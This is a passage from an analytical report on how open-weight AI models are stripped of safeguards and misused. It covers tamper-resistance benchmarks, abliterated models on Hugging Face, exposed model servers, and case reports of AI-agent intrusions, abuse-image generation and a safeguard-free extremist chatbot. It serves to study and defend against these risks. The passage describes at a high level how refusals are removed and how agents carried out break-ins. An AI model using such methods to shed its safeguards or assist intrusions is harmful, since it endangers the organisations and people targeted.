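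The researchers also required the tampered model to keep at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, an attack can appear to succeed when the model it produces complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its ability. One Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone. The condition is also a fair test of SDD, because a safeguard that makes tampered models much less capable should leave the attacker with no variation that meets it.

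At least one attack on each of the 21 models raised its harmfulness above 0.74 and left its abilities largely intact. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR held up best among the five published defences. The most effective attack on it raised harmfulness to about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without a defence. But even before any tampering, the version with TAR answered only about 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with 45% for the original. Some of that loss was due to answers in the wrong format, but most was due to wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, made the model less likely to become harmful through innocent fine-tuning but had almost no effect on deliberate attacks.

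The team then applied seven defences to three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general ability to the level of guessing, and the models' average harmfulness after deliberate tampering was still at least 0.70. With SDD and three others, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

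Some defences did work against a weaker attack, which used little training and mostly harmless data. One of them, Booster, cut harmfulness on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it, but the same tuning made no useful difference against a full-strength attack. Such defences may therefore protect a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly, but they don't stop a determined and competent attacker.

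Most of the models Hossain and colleagues tested were small. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones, and the largest reached 0.93. The team tested only defences meant to preserve refusals, which excludes data filtering, and did not test PATCHER. The evidence that either resists tampering still comes mainly from its developers.

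### Modular training

Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer who also wants a version with that knowledge has to train a second model, which is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

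Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM. The developer adds extra neurons to every layer of the model, grouped into one module per sensitive subject. The model trains on ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a text about virology, it can still use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the developer freezes the general weights so that only the virology module learns. Most of what the model learns about virology should therefore end up in that module. After training, the developer can keep or delete each module, so a single training run with four modules yields 16 possible versions of the model.

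Roland and colleagues tested this on children's stories with topic labels, and then on web pages, code and scientific papers, using modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering would have, with no loss of general performance. A small amount of further training restored the knowledge about as poorly as it does in a filtered model, but quickly restored it in a model that had gone through unlearning. The results held at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the larger the model, the harder it was, in relative terms, to restore the knowledge.

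A company could release the weights without the sensitive modules and offer the full version only to approved users on its own servers. Anthropic has mentioned modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, although it has not used GRAM in any of its products. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a task. The published results also come from a partnership with one of the method's potential users, and independent researchers have not yet attacked the method.

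### Why biology suits these methods better than computer intrusion

Filtering, unlearning and modular training all depend on separating dangerous knowledge from the rest. Anthropic warns that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can do this cleanly. TAR kept the model's score on computer security questions near guessing, and GRAM removed knowledge of the subject about as well as filtering would have. These results are only weak evidence that the ability to break into systems can be separated, because the tests measured knowledge of facts about computer security or the ability to predict text about it, and breaking into a system depends more on skill.

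Much of that skill is ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes and write programs that demonstrate them can both repair and attack software. A developer could filter every article about hacking out of the training data, and the model could still have most of what it needs to attack software. Removing the rest would make the model bad at programming, and few people would want such a model. Anyone with enough computing power could also restore the specialised hacking knowledge through further training, as Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests.

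Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts discovered by experiment. A model cannot easily derive these facts from general principles, and it cannot find them by trial and error without a laboratory. They are also easier to filter because they appear in a fairly small number of papers. Filtering is still imperfect, because the same papers are useful for vaccines and disease control, and O'Brien and colleagues removed a good deal of legitimate science along with their target. Fraud is probably the hardest to filter, because it requires a model to write fluently and adapt its tone to the reader, and no developer can remove those abilities from a language model.

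### The novice alone and the novice with a download

None of these experiments included novices. The researchers acted as attackers who knew how to train models, as worst-case evaluators usually do, so the safeguards' effect on amateurs has to be inferred.

An amateur working alone would probably have trouble modifying a model protected by almost any of these defences. They can perhaps follow instructions that work on an ordinary model, but could not tell why the instructions had failed on a protected one. With SDD, they might end up with a model that writes nonsense and conclude that the whole idea doesn't work. Their attempts would also tend to resemble the weak attack in TamperBench more than the strong one, since they would be unlikely to try 40 variations and compare the results. Even a modest increase in difficulty could therefore stop many people who work alone.

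A safeguard built into a model's weights does nothing to stop a person who downloads a version that an expert has already modified. Suppose that a safeguard defeats 99% of attempts to remove it, and that 200 capable people each try once. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. One success is enough for the amateur, because people share the versions that work. Real attempts are not independent, and a safeguard with no weakness would defeat them all, but TamperBench found a successful attack on every model it covered.

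Data filtering means the expert has to supply the missing knowledge. Someone who removes the refusals from a filtered model to write violent fiction, and then posts the result, has not put any virology back. Restoring it would take skill in training models, a collection of specialised documents and enough biology to choose them well, and the person would also have to be willing to share the result. Far fewer people meet all these conditions than can remove refusals. Modular training should have the same effect if the developer deletes the module before release, although the complete version would be an attractive target for theft.

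An amateur could instead try to give a filtered model the documents it lacks. Amateurs are especially bad at knowing which documents to look for, but somebody else could assemble the collection and share it in a scaffold. The model could then explain those documents, but it would probably be less help with problems they did not cover, which are what novices in a laboratory need help with.

All of this assumes that the amateur has to use the filtered model. If another developer has released an equally capable model without filtering, the amateur can download that one instead. Filtering then keeps the first developer's release from adding to the risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk that already exists. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed,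 how much, or how well it worked. Without such details, outsiders cannot easily tell whether an available model lacks the harmful knowledge or merely refuses to provide it.

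## Counts of modified models and exposed servers

An amateur who cannot remove a model's refusals can download a version that someone else has modified. Most of these versions are on Hugging Face, where anyone can search for them, so outsiders can count them and see roughly how often people download them. Researchers can also scan the internet for computers on which people run models themselves. From both methods, researchers can learn how easy it is to get a model that nobody supervises, but little about what people do with it.

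### Searches of Hugging Face

The simplest count is the number of models that appear when searching the site for "abliterated". WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, gives a count of more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. By October 2026, CBS News had found more than 8,000. The NPR report also cites NCITE, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that abliterated models outnumbered those whose safeguards people had removed by other methods.

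This series probably exaggerates the growth. Abliteration rests on research from 2024, so people who removed refusals before then used other methods and other labels, such as "uncensored". Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, included those labels in a search for 18 terms and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, about 0.4% of everything on Hugging Face. (A repository is one entry on the site, usually a single model.) One of the terms was "roleplay", which presumably also brought in some models that people had tuned for fiction without removing any refusals.

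Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had counted even more models, 11,598, two months earlier in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They started with models known to lack safeguards and used records of how models derive from one another to find more. But they counted any model without proper safeguards, including ordinary ones whose developers had never trained them to refuse.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models tagged with any of three such terms in July 2026. This is lower than the earlier October count of more than 8,000 for a single word, which is hard to explain unless the two searches worked differently.

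10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most useful breakdown. The researchers collected 17,727 search results, had a language model sort them, and discarded 30% as irrelevant. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were originals, in which somebody had changed the model's behavior, and 8,164 were repackaged copies of such models. The rest were mostly blends of several models. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

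| Date | Source | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WXXI News | "abliterated" | about 600 |
| July 2025 | Lin and colleagues | any model without proper safeguards | 11,598 |
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | any of 18 terms | 8,608 |
| March 2026 | 10a Labs | many terms, irrelevant results discarded | 12,360 |
| May 2026 | WXXI News | "abliterated" | over 6,000 |
| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | any of three tags | over 6,500 |
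| October 2026 | CBS News | "abliterated" | over 8,000 |

If 10a Labs' proportions also hold for the 8,000 models in the last row, only about 2,000 of them are originals. But 10a Labs found that people published more originals over time, about 89 a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once software had automated most of the work. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

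The maker of that software has given higher figures. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article from May 2026, reports his claim that people had used it to create more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He has an obvious interest in showing that his software is popular. 10a Labs' monthly figures imply that fewer than 1,000 originals had been made with it by early March, so his total probably includes many copies.

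### Copies and capable models

Copies inflate the count of distinct models, but they matter a great deal to amateurs, who may be able to use a copy when they could not use the original. Most copies are compressed. They store each weight less precisely, so they need less memory and can run on an ordinary computer.

Copies under other accounts also keep a model available after the original disappears. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified on Hugging Face had spread to other hosting platforms.

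A few people do most of this work. 10a Labs traced 52% of the copies to three accounts, and found that one producer's 192 originals had led to about 1,800 copies by others. Most producers had published only one model. Five accounts were responsible for 61% of the downloads that Sokhansanj recorded. These figures are good evidence that one skilled person's modification can serve many others.

The counts are much less informative about how dangerous the models are, because they give a small model from 2024 the same weight as a modified version of GLM-5.3. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is at most a few thousandths of the size of Kimi K3. Such models run easily at home, but they are far less capable than those that did well in recent tests of computer intrusion.

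Larger modified models are now available too, and a few of them could add more risk than thousands of small ones. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found several modified versions of GLM-5.3 and one of Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had taken down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, but others with similar descriptions stayed up.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an account of Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, describes removing refusals from the largest models as uncertain and often damaging to their performance, though researchers have done it with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Smaller modified models usually do comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj put 50 such requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for unmodified ones.

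### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads in total but had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. For comparison, a single ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million.

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. Ten models account for nearly half of that total, and seven of the ten are unmodified original releases. The most popular, an early model from the French company Mistral AI, had 20 million downloads. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

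Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face publishes downloads per repository, not per user. A programmer who downloaded a model to a newly rented computer every day would add 365 downloads in a year, while a company that hosted the model for 10,000 customers might add one. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, also warns that historical download data is "prone to large variations and unexplainable features".

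Hosted use was probably small until recently. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Since then, 10a Labs has described a commercial host that sells access to modified models from $0.20 per million input tokens. SC Media (2026) reported in September that a new company was offering a modified GLM-5.3 through a web browser. That model is too large for home computers, and the company's customers do not appear in any download count.

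### What people want modified models for

Software built around these models gives some evidence of how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of these applications, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It classed none as harmless, so the ambiguous label is not grounds for suspicion. The malicious category covered tools for hacking and fraud, but also applications for any content that specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. But criminals have little reason to publish their software, so a search of GitHub would miss much of what they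 use.

Security research is one of the clearest lawful uses of modified models. Companies hire people to attack their systems and find weaknesses before real attackers do, and a model that refuses to write attacks is not much help to them. Hugging Face had a similar problem when closed models blocked its investigation of its own breach. According to SC Media, some security firms find modified models valuable for imitating attackers, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. A researcher at NCITE told NPR that police might also use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks.

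Other people use uncensored models for fiction. 10a Labs classed 92 of the applications as tools for sexual role-play or storytelling, and Lin and colleagues found role-play and storytelling among the main services built on uncensored models. Much of this is presumably lawful writing for adults that mainstream chatbots decline to produce, but Lin and colleagues also found role-play that sexualised children.

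Needless refusals are another reason. WXXI News notes that users of mainstream chatbots complain about having innocuous requests refused, and someone who was refused help with a crime novel or a medical question may look for a model that will answer. The maker of the software in the Financial Times article compares a model to a search engine and objects more broadly to a handful of large companies deciding what it may tell people.

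Experts disagree about whether these benefits justify public hosting. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought that offering the modified models to everyone was a different matter. His distinction is especially relevant to people with little technical skill.

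None of these sources measures what share of users have harmful aims. If a million people use modified models, the number who intend to commit a serious crime could be 1,000 (one in a thousand) or ten (one in 100,000), and the download figures would be the same. Those figures show that access is easy, but estimating how many people would misuse the models, and how likely they are to succeed, requires other evidence.

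### Servers that strangers can reach

A model running on someone's own computer normally leaves no trace that outsiders can study, unless the computer accepts requests from the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts requests only from the same machine unless the computer's owner changes a setting. Some owners do, deliberately or by mistake, and strangers can then find the computer and use the model on it.

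The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for exposed servers over 293 days and published the results in January 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for roughly three-quarters of the observations.

The total is therefore a poor guide to how many servers are open on a given day. An earlier survey, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 exposed servers, only 1,500 of which answered at least one of two test questions. Much of the difference probably comes from adding up nearly ten months of scans, though exposure may also have grown since the earlier survey. Home internet connections sometimes change address, so the larger figure may include some machines more than once.

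The scans let researchers read the standing instructions that owners had given to roughly a quarter of the models, according to Reuters' report on the study (Carrier Management, 2026). They judged that the instructions for 7.5% of these models, or about 2% of all the models observed, could enable harmful activity. The share among the rest could be higher or lower, since the researchers could not read their instructions.

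SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with explicit instructions for the model to drop its safeguards. These were about 0.1% of the hosts, but the true number could be higher because most instructions were hidden. Instructions do not change a model's weights, so this figure cannot be added to the counts of modified models on Hugging Face.

Instructions that could enable harm are weak evidence that anyone has caused harm. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne described the use of these servers as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal", but the study does not estimate the share of each. Many owners probably have ordinary reasons for running a model themselves. *Guardrails Under Test* mentions cost, privacy and regulatory compliance.

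The study gives better evidence of another risk, that strangers can use these computers for free and without supervision. An amateur who found one would not need a suitable computer of their own or an account with a hosting company. Nearly half of the exposed computers also advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code. However, most of the models were small, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Models of that size can write spam and phishing messages in bulk, but would probably be little help with a difficult intrusion.

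Exposed servers are also a poor sample of private use. Many of their owners were probably careless, whereas someone who runs a model to plan a crime has good reason to keep strangers out, so scans will tend to miss the users who matter most to a study of misuse.

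## Case reports of attacks and crimes

Counts of models and servers leave out the people who use them. Case reports begin with an attack or a crime, so each involves somebody who tried to use AI for harm. A case fully supports the argument about released models only if the model was open-weight, somebody had adapted it, and the user was unskilled. A case in which somebody changed the weights is stronger evidence about open releases than one in which attackers changed only the scaffold, because many scaffolds also work with closed models.

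### Break-ins run by AI agents

In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access to or took data from 10 of them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the campaign, and Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* describes its findings. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source scaffold that lets a model work on its own until it reaches its goal or runs out of options. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, and the attackers often supplied little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

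Thirteen of the operations used GLM-5.2 and twelve used versions of DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both developers release open-weight models. The attackers claimed that the work was authorised, and neither company's models refused it, so the attackers had little reason to change the weights, and nobody seems to have done so. They changed the scaffold by adding a set of attack skills that the public version lacks.

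The attackers were probably not novices. Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that they were collecting intelligence for Chinese interests. Seven of the targets belonged to the semiconductor and advanced-manufacturing supply chain, and others worked on defence or human rights. For one target, somebody had gathered network addresses and shared passwords before the agent started. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and outdated software. Unit 42 thinks AI increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. One person or a small team targeted 19 organisations within two weeks. Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to let capable attackers make more attempts with the same staff.

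State-linked groups also have reasons to choose open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* notes that attackers can run them locally, without the restrictions of foreign AI services. It quotes a SentinelOne consultant who says that China has spent a decade training hackers and now has capable domestic models too.

Help Net Security does not report whether these attackers ran the models themselves or paid a host to run them. If they paid a host, a closed model that complied as readily would have worked just as well.

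A much larger campaign that autumn also used Cairn. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for Cairn installations that their owners had accidentally left open. He found about two dozen in malicious use and watched the attackers at work. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes the most active attacker. From September 25, this person's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops, and succeeded at over 100. The attacker's instructions to the agents totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

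Fagerland estimated the cost at $5,000 in tokens, or about $50 for each successful break-in. About one in twelve attempts succeeded, so the cost per site attempted was roughly $4. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* describes the cost figure as an estimate rather than a confirmed bill. The break-ins varied in importance. The appliance company SharkNinja said its hacked site held only product support information, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker had taken.

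It is uncertain how much the campaign depended on an open-weight model. Fagerland thought the attacker had combined DeepSeek with Anthropic's Claude Code, but TechRadar adds that the combination was very difficult to determine. Claude Code is a program for running AI agents that can be connected to other companies' models, so the attacker may have used a closed model for part of the work, or may have used Claude Code only to run DeepSeek's model.

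The attacker's skill is unknown too. The instructions listed preferred methods of intrusion, which suggests some knowledge of the field. Fagerland said the way the agents found into one large company was "not script kiddie stuff", but he was describing the agents' work, and a novice who gave the same software the same goal might have got the same result.

An agent had done much worse in a case from a few months earlier. In July 2026, Unit 42 described an operator who had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, another open-source scaffold, and sent it instructions through a messaging app. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the agent chose targets and tried to break into them, but never succeeded. The operator did better by hand, getting into three of the more than 460 systems they attacked. Better models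 or scaffolds might explain why agents succeeded so often in the autumn, but so might easier targets.

### State hackers, extortionists and "skids"

A third scaffold, ARTEX, spread among several kinds of attackers in the autumn. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese state-linked group, which it calls Vapor Panda, started using ARTEX on October 17 and targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks. The group mainly used DeepSeek and a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person directed the work throughout.

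The number of victims depends on how strictly one counts. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations after a break-in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives about 140 compromised targets, including intrusions of which CrowdStrike was only moderately confident. The gain in speed is clearer, as a CrowdStrike executive said that a person typing commands usually issues up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Experts can evidently make good use of such an agent.

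People outside state groups also used ARTEX. CrowdStrike attributed attacks on South Korean financial institutions to what was probably one individual in China, and Google's researchers saw extortion gangs using the software. Rohit Nambiar, one of the Google researchers, called the campaign the work of "unsophisticated skids", meaning script kiddies. Of the statements in these reports, his comes closest to claiming that unskilled people carried out serious attacks with an open scaffold. iTnews does not report how Google assessed the attackers' skill or which models each of them used.

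The developer of ARTEX withdrew the code in October because people misused it, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. A scaffold is therefore as hard to recall as a set of weights. In all of these cases, the scaffold contained the adaptation that made the model useful to attackers.

### Hijacked models

Attackers also look for models on other people's computers. SentinelLABS had counted many exposed servers but could not tell from its scans how many strangers were using them. The security company Symantec instead set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from people or programs checking what was there or trying stolen passwords for AI services.

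One visitor sent the decoy complete instructions for an attack agent. The agent was to find new targets, break into them, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. An attacker who hijacks a model stays anonymous and avoids being banned by a provider, as they would by running an open-weight model privately, but the hijacked model's owner pays for the computing.

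The case shows that somebody had built the agent and was trying to use it, but not whether it would have succeeded, because the decoy had no working model behind it. The agent did not depend on open weights. It looked for privately run models and for gateways to companies' paid accounts, which may lead to closed models. Symantec's researchers believe that the tool lowers the skill an attacker needs, since the operator can give the model a goal and let it work. That is plausible for anyone who receives a finished copy, but whoever assembled the agent's roughly 74 tools presumably knew a good deal more.

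### An amateur with a closed model

The best-documented unskilled attacker used a closed model. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a person who had used Claude to make ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The person sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written or repaired the most important parts of the program without Claude.

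The case is good evidence that a model can help an amateur do something they could not otherwise do. It is also evidence that the amateur did not need an open-weight model, since the seller got past a closed model's safeguards for long enough to produce something people might buy. Anthropic could then read the conversations, assess the seller's ability and close the account, though the seller could still have moved to an open-weight model.

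Skilled groups have used closed models too. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese government. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, and only a few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

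An amateur might prefer a closed model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Fortune that comparable open models are cheaper but may be harder to set up (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). A person with little technical skill may care more about convenience than about the risk of losing an account.

### Image models and child sexual abuse material

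The use of image models to produce child sexual abuse material fits the argument more closely than any of the computer intrusions. Much of the public evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. In October 2023, the IWF reported that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law.

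The IWF found that offenders mostly used Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, and versions of it fine-tuned for this purpose. They could download the software legally and run it offline. In 2024, the IWF described a web page with links to fine-tuned models of 128 named victims of past abuse. Someone had already made these models, so others only had to download them. This case plainly illustrates the argument's third premise, and here the change was made to the model's weights.

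The image is itself the harm, as with the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues assessed. An offender doesn't need to do laboratory work or break into a defended network, so we can learn little from the case about crimes that require either.

It is harder to show that the offenders were unskilled. The IWF counts images, and one person can produce thousands. Its count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, but these figures don't show how many people made the videos or how much technical knowledge they had. Members of a dark-web forum who exchange technical advice may also be more skilled than the average offender.

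Few court records of individual cases answer all three questions. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. They alleged that he had used add-ons made by other people, the kind of borrowed adaptation the argument predicts. But press reports described him as a software engineer, so he was comfortable with computers even if he could not have built an image model. In November 2023, a North Carolina court sentenced a child psychiatrist to 40 years in prison for offences that included using a web-based AI application to alter photographs of real children. He apparently needed no technical skill, but it was not made public whether the website used an open-weight model.

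Closed models have also produced such material. In January 2026, the IWF said it had found criminal images of girls that forum users claimed to have made with Grok, xAI's closed model.

On balance, this is the clearest case of people misusing adapted released models. It is probably also the clearest case of unskilled people doing so, because downloading a finished model and typing a description takes little ability. Nobody has published a survey of the offenders' skills, so this second judgment is based on how easy the software is to use.

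### Terrorist plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counted more than 30 cases as of July 2026, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

The published totals do not separate open-weight models from closed ones, or modified models from unmodified ones. The number of tools does not show how many cases involved each type of model, because a single chatbot could account for most cases. The death toll does not measure how much AI contributed to the attacks, because it includes any deaths that would have happened without a chatbot.

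One of the deadliest cases involved a closed model. In November 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed at least a dozen people. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) quotes Tech Against Terrorism as saying that the "in-house engineer" of the group behind the attack had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. The word "engineer" suggests some technical ability, though not necessarily with bombs. Because the engineer also used YouTube, it is harder to tell what ChatGPT added.

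GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three incidents from 2025 but cautions that AI's specific effect in each is also hard to determine. The incidents were an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in the Finnish town of Pirkkala, and an explosive device thrown onto subway tracks in New York. The Finnish attacker used generative AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack, and the man arrested in New York claimed that AI had helped him make the device. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* raises the question of how much risk AI adds, since people can already find bomb instructions elsewhere on the internet.

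The researcher Antonia Jülich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, which describe how the organisation used AI over several years. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The first four are closed. Meta and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, but people can use their chatbots without downloading a model.

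In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Jülich describes a group's members using AI to study failed attacks, improve their weapons and learn how to arm drones. A former commander told her that trial and error can be fatal, and that AI gave the group accuracy. This is good reason to think the group valued the help, but it is a former member's recollection and cannot show how well the group would have done with manuals and search engines. Many of the members were also experienced fighters, even if they knew little about explosives or drones.

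The clearest example of changed weights in this field is a commercial chatbot rather than an attack. A self-described Nazi removed a model's safeguards and, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88. Tech Against Terrorism included the model in its second benchmark, from October 2026. The chatbot answered questions about making explosives and biological toxins. Customers needed no technical skill, so the case meets the first two conditions and could easily meet the third. But LBC does not report how many people bought access, or that any of them planned an attack.

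### The cases compared

The table gives the best answer available to each question.

| Case | Open-weight model? | What was adapted | Unskilled actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 operations with Cairn | Yes | Scaffold | Probably not |
| Campaign against 1,200 websites | At least in part | Scaffold | Unknown |
| Operator using Hermes Agent | Yes | Scaffold | Probably not |
| Vapor Panda | At least in part | Scaffold | No |
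| South Korean financial institutions | Unknown | Scaffold | Unknown |
| Agent sent to Symantec's decoy | Unknown | Scaffold | Unknown |
| Ransomware seller | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Espionage with Claude Code | No | Instructions; otherwise unknown | No |
| Abuse images on a dark-web forum | Mostly | Weights | Probably many |
| Wisconsin prosecution | Yes | Weights, by other people | Not with computers |
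| North Carolina conviction | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently |
| Red Fort bombing | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Boko Haram | Mostly not | Unknown | Mixed |
| Nazi chatbot | Yes | Weights | Users unknown |

Only the cases involving abuse images come close to meeting all three conditions. None of the intrusions is known to have involved modified weights, and the only intruder or malware maker whom investigators clearly identified as unskilled used Claude, whose weights have not been released.

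### Which cases come to light

The scarcity of complete matches is weaker evidence that such misuse is rare than it would be if misuse of closed models were not easier to discover. A closed model's provider can search its own logs, as Anthropic did. Outsiders found much of the open-weight activity by luck. Fagerland found control panels that attackers had left open, and Help Net Security reports that the agent in the July case exposed its operator by misconfiguring a file server.

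Suppose providers detect and publish 20% of serious misuse of closed models, while outsiders discover 2% of serious misuse of open-weight ones. If the public record contained ten closed-model cases and five open-weight cases, the true numbers would be 50 and 250. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so we cannot tell from the reported cases which kind of model criminals use more.

It is less clear whether case reports include too many amateurs or too few. Careless attackers are easier to find, and amateurs are perhaps more often careless, so they could be overrepresented. But investigators have little reason to write about an amateur who tried to break into a system and failed.

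Many of the organisations that publish these reports also profit from concern about AI attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Expands Frontier AI Defense with Armadin Partnership* (April 2026) promotes a service against the kind of attack that Unit 42 investigates. CrowdStrike and Symantec also sell security products. This is a reason to treat their language and broader estimates with caution, but not to doubt the incidents. In the campaign against 1,200 websites, Reuters independently identified victims, and several companies acknowledged an incident.

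Trends are harder to establish than single cases. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. Attacks probably increased, since ARTEX was spreading at the time, but part of the rise may reflect better detection. iTnews notes that ARTEX leaves its own name in files and accounts, which makes it unusually easy to recognise, and CrowdStrike would have known to look for it by then.

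Investigators often have to infer an attacker's skill from the attack itself. This was reasonable when people did the work, because a difficult intrusion required a capable intruder. When an AI agent does the work, a novice may achieve an impressive result, and an expert may type a one-line goal to save time.

Conversations between attackers and their models are better evidence, because they show what a person knew to ask for and what they could not fix alone. Anthropic could judge the ransomware seller's skill from such conversations. CrowdStrike recovered some of Vapor Panda's instructions, which included requests for specific technical information that a beginner would be unlikely to think of. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, investigators can usually read the conversations only if the attacker makes a mistake or the police seize the computer.

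## Controls by developers, hosts and governments

Before a criminal can use an open-weight model, its developer has to publish it, a website has to distribute it and somebody has to run it. Any of these parties can refuse, but refusing has less effect as the file spreads. A developer who withholds a model keeps it from everyone, while a company that turns away a customer affects only that customer, who can try another. The police can usually act only once they learn that someone has planned or committed a crime.

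### Deciding whether to release

Withholding a dangerous model's weights can be a strong defence, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview from the UK AI Security Institute. Unless someone steals the weights, neither novices nor experts can modify the model.

Developers who publish some models but not others usually decide by setting a capability threshold. They specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous to release, test each model for them, and hold back any model that has them. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and published it only after running worst-case tests.

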